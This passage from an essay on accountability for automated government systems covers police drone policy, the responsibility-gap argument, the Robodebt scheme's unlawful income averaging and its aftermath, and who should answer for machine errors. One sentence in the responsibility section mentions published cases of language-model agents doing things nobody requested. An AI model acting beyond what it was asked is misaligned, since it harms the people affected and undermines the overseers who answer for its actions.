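In 2026 the department proposed a new policy to the Police Commission, its civilian oversight body. EFF, which has repeatedly opposed the drone program, calls the draft "grossly inadequate" and warns that it could lead to general surveillance of the city. Even if the final policy turns out well, its timing is a problem, because for two years anyone who wanted to know whether a particular flight broke the rules had to judge it by a document written for a smaller program.

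A fair argument for flying first is that officers who have never used drones will write a poor policy for them. A short trial would give them that experience, with a fixed end date and a limit on the number of drones, similar to the camera pilot's limits. Under Proposition E, though, the department can keep using a technology after submitting its policy unless the supervisors vote to stop it. The supervisors would have a stronger position if they approved money for more drones only after the commission adopted a policy listing the permitted flights.

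## Establishing who is responsible and repairing the harm

A written policy, like the one San Francisco's police drone use expanded beyond, lets people judge whether an official broke a rule. But a machine can hurt someone even when every official followed the rules. Somebody then has to repair the damage, though some philosophers argue that when the machine is autonomous, nobody may deserve the blame.

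### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. He had in mind machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, so that their makers can no longer predict what they will do. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
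2. The makers of an autonomous machine cannot foresee everything it will do, and its operators do not control each act.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because nobody can punish it in a way that matters to it.
4. Some of the harm that autonomous machines do is therefore nobody's fault.

Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, since somebody ought to be answerable for deaths in war.

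Two invented cases test the premises. In one, a bus camera fines a woman for parking in a legal bay that is missing from its map. In the other, a patrol robot that adjusts how it moves based on experience backs away from a pushchair and breaks a man's foot.

The first premise seems right about blame in both cases, because it would be unfair to condemn an engineer for something she could not have known. But it doesn't settle who should pay, and the city owes the woman her $50 even if everyone involved was careful.

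The second premise is false for the fine. Somebody drew up the map and somebody else accepted it, and either could have checked it against the street. For the robot, the premise is half true. Nobody could have predicted that it would reverse at that moment, but it was foreseeable that a 300-pound machine moving among pedestrians would sooner or later hit one. That is enough to oblige the operator to test the rear sensors and limit the speed. Courts usually ask whether a person could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, rather than the exact event. Likewise, researchers have now published so many cases of language-model agents doing things nobody requested that an agency can hardly claim to be surprised when its own agent does the same.

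The third premise holds in both cases. Switching the robot off may protect the next pedestrian, but it doesn't punish the robot.

The conclusion therefore holds only for a small class of harms, those of a kind that nobody could reasonably foresee from a machine that people had tested and supervised properly. Such harms are accidents, as when a tree that looks healthy falls on a car and nobody is to blame.

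Critics of the argument also point out that the operator chose to deploy the machine. The city could have sent a guard, but a person chose the robot knowing that it carried risks. This reply is weaker when a council, a purchasing office and a vendor each made part of the choice and each part looked reasonable.

An agency can guard against that by assigning duties before launch. If one named official is responsible for the map and another for the robot's speed, the first has failed in her duty when a bay is missing from the map, whether or not she foresaw the ticket that resulted.

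Finally, the law can make someone pay without proof of fault, which is called strict liability. Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, suggests it for mistakes in the use of lethal force by autonomous police devices, along with the principle that the more autonomous a device is, the less lethal it should be. Strict liability would get the man with the broken foot his hospital costs quickly. It would not resolve Sparrow's concern, because a police department could pay for a death out of its insurance without anyone explaining it. The law would also need to require an explanation.

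### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that when an automated system fails, people may blame the wrong person. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the machine and the company behind it. The person is usually whoever was closest to the controls, even if they could have done little to prevent the failure.

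Suppose the patrol robot had a remote supervisor who was watching eight robots and got a two-second warning before it hit the man. Firing the supervisor would satisfy the demand for a culprit, but it would also let off whoever decided that one person could watch eight robots. Assigning duties beforehand makes this problem worse if the agency gives someone a duty without the power to fulfil it.

A fair test is whether a competent person in the same post, with the same information and time, could have prevented the harm. If not, investigators should turn to the people who designed the post. The test also stops careless officials from using Elish's idea of the crumple zone as an excuse. Robert Dillon's lawsuit alleges that police in Florida kept evidence in his favour from the court after a wrong face-recognition match. If they did, they were not a crumple zone, because they could easily have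 disclosed the evidence.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of these ideas because investigators have published much of what officials knew. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services, which included the welfare agency Centrelink, used the scheme to recover benefits from people who it thought had under-reported their wages.

The program took the tax office's figure for a person's annual pay and divided it evenly across the fortnights in the year, or in the period the employer had listed. It then compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher and the person did not explain why, the program calculated a debt.

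In a hypothetical case, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $26,000 in all. She then loses her job and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight.

- Averaged income: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 a fortnight
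- Supposed debt: 13 × $450 = $5,850
- With the scheme's 10 percent penalty: $6,435

She owed nothing. If her employer had listed the correct dates, the program would have averaged only over the months she worked, but employers did not always do so. Even correct dates would not have helped a casual worker whose hours changed from week to week.

The rule was both inaccurate and unlawful because an annual average does not show what a person actually earned or received in each fortnight, and Australia's Social Security Act bases benefits on those fortnightly amounts. The penalty was even harder to justify because it required evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income.

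The government conceded the point in November 2019 in a test case. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) describes how Centrelink pursued Deanna Amato, a Legal Aid client, for $2,754. Centrelink sent the letters to an old address, added a penalty when she didn't reply, and seized her tax refund before she knew of any debt. In its order, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court*, the court stated that the decision-maker could not have been satisfied that she owed the amount claimed.

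### Making people prove that they owed nothing

Before Robodebt, Centrelink averaged incomes only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. Compliance officers examined the file and could demand records from the employer. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the average, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the passages describing this change. One aim was to involve as few staff as possible, since the savings depended on it. Staff had reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files for each earlier year, while the new scheme started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three years.

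When records are old, the outcome depends heavily on who has to prove the debt. Suppose that 60 of 100 alleged debts are wrong, and that only 20 of those 60 people can still find their payslips. If recipients have to disprove the debts, the other 40 wrong debts stand. If the agency has to prove them, those 40 are dropped unless it finds evidence, though it will also fail to prove some of the 40 correct debts. An agency that thinks this too generous can ask employers for the records, as Centrelink used to do.

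### The warnings

The 60 percent figure comes from the Royal Commission, the public inquiry that later investigated the scheme. It said the pilot results implied that this share of the planned cases would end in a debt that was probably inaccurate. Officials had many other warnings.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services advise that averaging may conflict with the law and produce wrong debts | The proposal that goes to Cabinet in March 2015 does not mention averaging and says that no new law is needed |
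| 2015 | The pilot produces many debts based only on averages | Human Services expands the scheme |
| Over several years | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly reject averaging as proof of a debt | The scheme continues |
| January 2017 | A Centrelink worker tells a journalist that debts are often wrong | A media statement calls the claims incorrect |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates | Officials give a false account of the 2014 advice, and the Ombudsman concludes that the system follows the law |
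| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging breaks the law | The government stops relying on averaging alone two months later |

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,070 each. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Some people died by suicide after receiving the demands, and the Royal Commission found that neither department reviewed the scheme as a whole in response to these deaths.

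This case leaves little room for a responsibility gap, because the program did what people had programmed it to do. Government lawyers had foreseen the error before launch, and ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme at any time over four years. Elish's warning applies in an unexpected way, since the blame fell on the people subject to the scheme. Many told the court they felt ashamed at being branded welfare cheats.

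### What happened to the officials

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations and criticised several people by name. Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had signed a document saying the scheme needed a change in the law. A few weeks later he took a version to Cabinet that said it did not. The Commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he never asked why the advice had changed. It also found that Alan Tudge, who became human services minister in 2016, had abused his power by using welfare recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

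A sealed chapter referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. The agency's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The agency found that the other four, including Morrison and the former head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

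The finding on Morrison, which he welcomed, is consistent with the Royal Commission's, because a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reports Morrison's view that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice. That is a reasonable defence for a minister who receives one piece of advice, but a weaker one if he receives two contradictory pieces within weeks.

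Nobody will face prosecution as a result of the referrals. The anti-corruption agency could question people in private hearings, but courts cannot use key admissions from those hearings in a criminal trial, and the agency judged the remaining evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. An inquiry with such powers uncovers more of the truth but makes it harder to punish anyone. That is probably worthwhile when hundreds of thousands of people need an explanation, but it makes ordinary records more important, because a prosecutor can use an email from 2015 even if its author later confesses in private.

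The process was also slow. The agency first decided in 2024 to take no action. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a retired judge reconsidered the referrals. The report came out in March 2026, more than six years after the scheme ended.

### Two settlements

In November 2020, on the day set for trial, the government settled a class action over the scheme, agreeing to pay $112 million without admitting liability, on top of refunding what it had taken. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. The judge called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that officials had known it was unlawful, and wrote that a blunder is usually a more likely explanation than a conspiracy.

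The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action sought to appeal against the first settlement, and the government agreed to a second over the same scheme. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) approved it in June. The second settlement is worth up to $548.5 million, nearly five times the first, including $475 million for compensation.

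The new documents supported a claim of misfeasance in public office. To commit this civil wrong, a public officer must have acted beyond their legal power and either known this or been recklessly indifferent to it. They must also have intended harm, known it was likely, or consciously disregarded the risk of it, and the act must have caused damage. The judge thought the claim was strongest from 2017 onwards, when the scheme's problems had become well known. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether any official committed the wrong.

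People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed $1,750 without further proof. Those who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get $1,000 if they show some loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Close relatives and partners of someone whose death a Robodebt contributed to can also claim if the death made them ill.

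Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people registered for the settlement. That is far fewer than the 433,000 who received unlawful debts. After the litigation funder takes its $35 million, compensation averages no more than about $3,500 per person, before interest. One objector pointed out that the first settlement had not required registration, and that vulnerable people were the least likely to realise they had to register. The government held the records of every debt, so it could have paid at least the fixed sum without waiting for people to register.

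Services Australia expects the fixed payments to be made between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*, updated October 2026). The Australian Government has promised laws so that the payments do not reduce anyone's benefits (*Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*).

Garbutt-Young puts the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. This is roughly the sum of the two settlements and the $1.763 billion in cancelled debts, so most of it was probably money the government never had a right to. But the budget package containing Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, and the settlements alone will have cost up to $660 million.

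Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek, three ministers in the present government, say in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. Their count seems to omit the last item on the Royal Commission's list, which would end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents. The anti-corruption agency reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. Rules for automated decisions have been slower to arrive, and in March 2026 Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

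### What a person needs in order to contest a decision

Compensation for Robodebt came years late because people had little chance to stop a wrong debt at the start. A person needs at least five things to contest an automated decision, and the scheme often failed to provide them.

- **Notice that arrives before the penalty.** Deanna Amato learned of her debt only after the government had taken her tax refund. If a letter gets no reply, the agency should check the address before treating silence as an admission.
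- **Reasons.** Letters did not explain how or why a debt had arisen, and for some periods they did not even give a telephone number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A useful letter would have said, "We divided your annual pay by 26."
- **The evidence.** The agency should hand over the figures it used and look at what it already has. The Centrelink whistleblower said that staff were not allowed to check the program's results against documents people had sent in earlier.
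- **Access to the method.** The Royal Commission wanted departments to explain their automated systems in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. Calo and Citron describe a benefits system in Colorado that applied more than 900 rules on which the public never had a chance to comment. Some of them denied people food stamps in violation of state law.
- **A person with the power to reverse the decision.** Tribunal members had that power over individual debts, but not over the scheme. Each winner won alone, and the department went on sending the same demand to others.

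The last problem is fairly easy to fix. The Royal Commission recommended setting up a system to alert senior officials to important tribunal decisions, and publishing first-instance rulings that reach significant legal conclusions. Lawyers could then cite those rulings in later cases. The Royal Commission also recommended that the agency stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows it to continue. Without that pause, the agency can take the money before the person wins an appeal.

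### Courts, police technology and source code

People accused on the basis of police technology also face judges who seldom ask whether the technology works. American courts routinely defer to an officer's judgment that there was good reason to stop or search someone. Legal research on state and federal court opinions finds that officers increasingly rely on machines for that judgment, and that courts have not insisted on examining whether the machines are reliable. The research proposes that judges consider reliability whenever they decide whether a search or seizure was reasonable.

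Judges defer to police officers because an officer has training and was at the scene, and a lawyer can cross-examine the officer about both. None of this applies to a program that flags a face or a sound. The Kentucky ruling against arrests based on an uncorroborated AI match suggests that some judges recognize the difference. Better rulings would still do little for people whom police stop and release, because their cases rarely reach a judge.

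Breathalyzers show how hard it can be for defendants to examine the software used to produce evidence against them. Schneier on Security reports that American courts have found serious flaws in the devices and their software, yet manufacturers and courts often refuse to let defendants see the source code. In the few cases where a court ordered disclosure, it usually came after years of expensive litigation, which people charged with drunk driving can rarely afford.

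Manufacturers worry that competitors will copy the code, and police worry that offenders will learn to evade the machine. A judge can address most of these concerns by letting a defence expert examine the code under an order not to disclose it. If the company refuses even that, the prosecution should not be allowed to use the machine's result.

A court should ask which material could reveal the suspected error and order that, because the defence does not always need source code. Robodebt's fault was visible in one sentence about dividing income by 26. The sign's log would have helped an English driver whose camera lagged behind the sign, while source code would hardly have helped. A neural network's code shows how the program runs, not what it learned, so the expert has to be able to test the trained program on new examples.

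### Whom to sue

The operator is usually the easiest party to hold liable, at least for a refund. In Robodebt, the strongest claim was unjust enrichment, which requires someone to give back money they had no legal right to receive. Claimants did not have to prove that anyone had been careless. But the claim did not cover distress, and the about 52,000 people who had paid nothing could not use it. Negligence might have covered distress, but in 2021 the judge doubted that the government owed these people a duty of care.

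Suing an individual official is much harder, because misfeasance depends on the official's state of mind. Even a successful claim might not cost the official anything, because the government is generally liable for what its employees do at work. The main sanctions for officials are therefore discipline, dismissal and public criticism. Discipline and dismissal may no longer be possible once an official retires, so the Royal Commission wanted the law to allow disciplinary declarations against former officials and former agency heads.

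Vendors mostly answer to the operator, under a contract that the person the system acts against cannot enforce. *Government-to-Robot Enforcement* (Morse, 2019) proposes that the government bring a single claim against a software maker for the total loss its program causes. Morse starts from programs that apply the law for private users, such as tax software or a timekeeping program that wrongly deducts breaks from workers' hours. Losing pay for two 15-minute breaks a day costs a worker on $10 an hour about $1,000 a year. If the program did this to 10 million workers, they would lose $10 billion a year, but a lawsuit by one worker against one employer would recover almost none of it.

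The maker would be liable without proof of fault. Morse would also multiply the damages to account for violations that nobody detects:

charge per detected error = harm per error ÷ share of errors detected

The camera in the earlier example sent 995 wrong notices a month at $50 each. If only 199, a fifth, were discovered, the vendor would owe $50 ÷ 0.2 = $250 for each. The total would be $49,750, the same as if every error had been discovered. The vendor would pass the expected cost on to its customers, so a riskier program would cost more than a careful one.

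Morse sees several drawbacks. Software makers and regulators who deal with each other constantly may start doing each other favours. Individuals would bring fewer claims of their own, and the law would lose some of the unusual cases that change it. Her example is Edith Windsor's estate tax dispute, which led the US Supreme Court to require federal recognition of same-sex marriages that were valid under state law.

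Applying her idea to enforcement systems raises another problem, because the government is the vendor's customer. A town that profits from wrong tickets has little reason to sue the company that produces them. Someone else, such as a state attorney general, would need the right to sue, and the money should go to the people who received those tickets. The proposal also works only for errors the vendor made. Public officials designed Robodebt, so suing a software company would not have held the people who chose the rule responsible.

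When a single harm involves several of these errors, more than one person should answer for it. The operator should always pay the subject first and recover the money from others later, so that nobody has to wait for a refund while an agency and its vendor argue.

| Error | Who should answer for it | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule conflicts with the law | The senior official who approved it, and any minister who knew of the conflict | The legal advice and the signed approval |
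| The program departs from the written rule | The vendor's project head, and the official who accepted the program | The specification, version history and test results |
| A map or setting is wrong | The manager responsible for that data | The dated copy the system used, and the log of changes |
| A reviewer approves a case that is plainly wrong | The reviewer, or the manager if the reviewer lacked time or evidence | What the reviewer saw, and for how long |
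| A robot injures a bystander | The official who authorised the patrol, and the vendor if a part or program failed | The patrol order, safety tests and movement log |
| A known fault continues | The official who received the warning and could have stopped the system | The dated warning and the reply |
| An agency misleads an investigator | The official who approved the false answer | The drafts, and the investigator's own log of communications |
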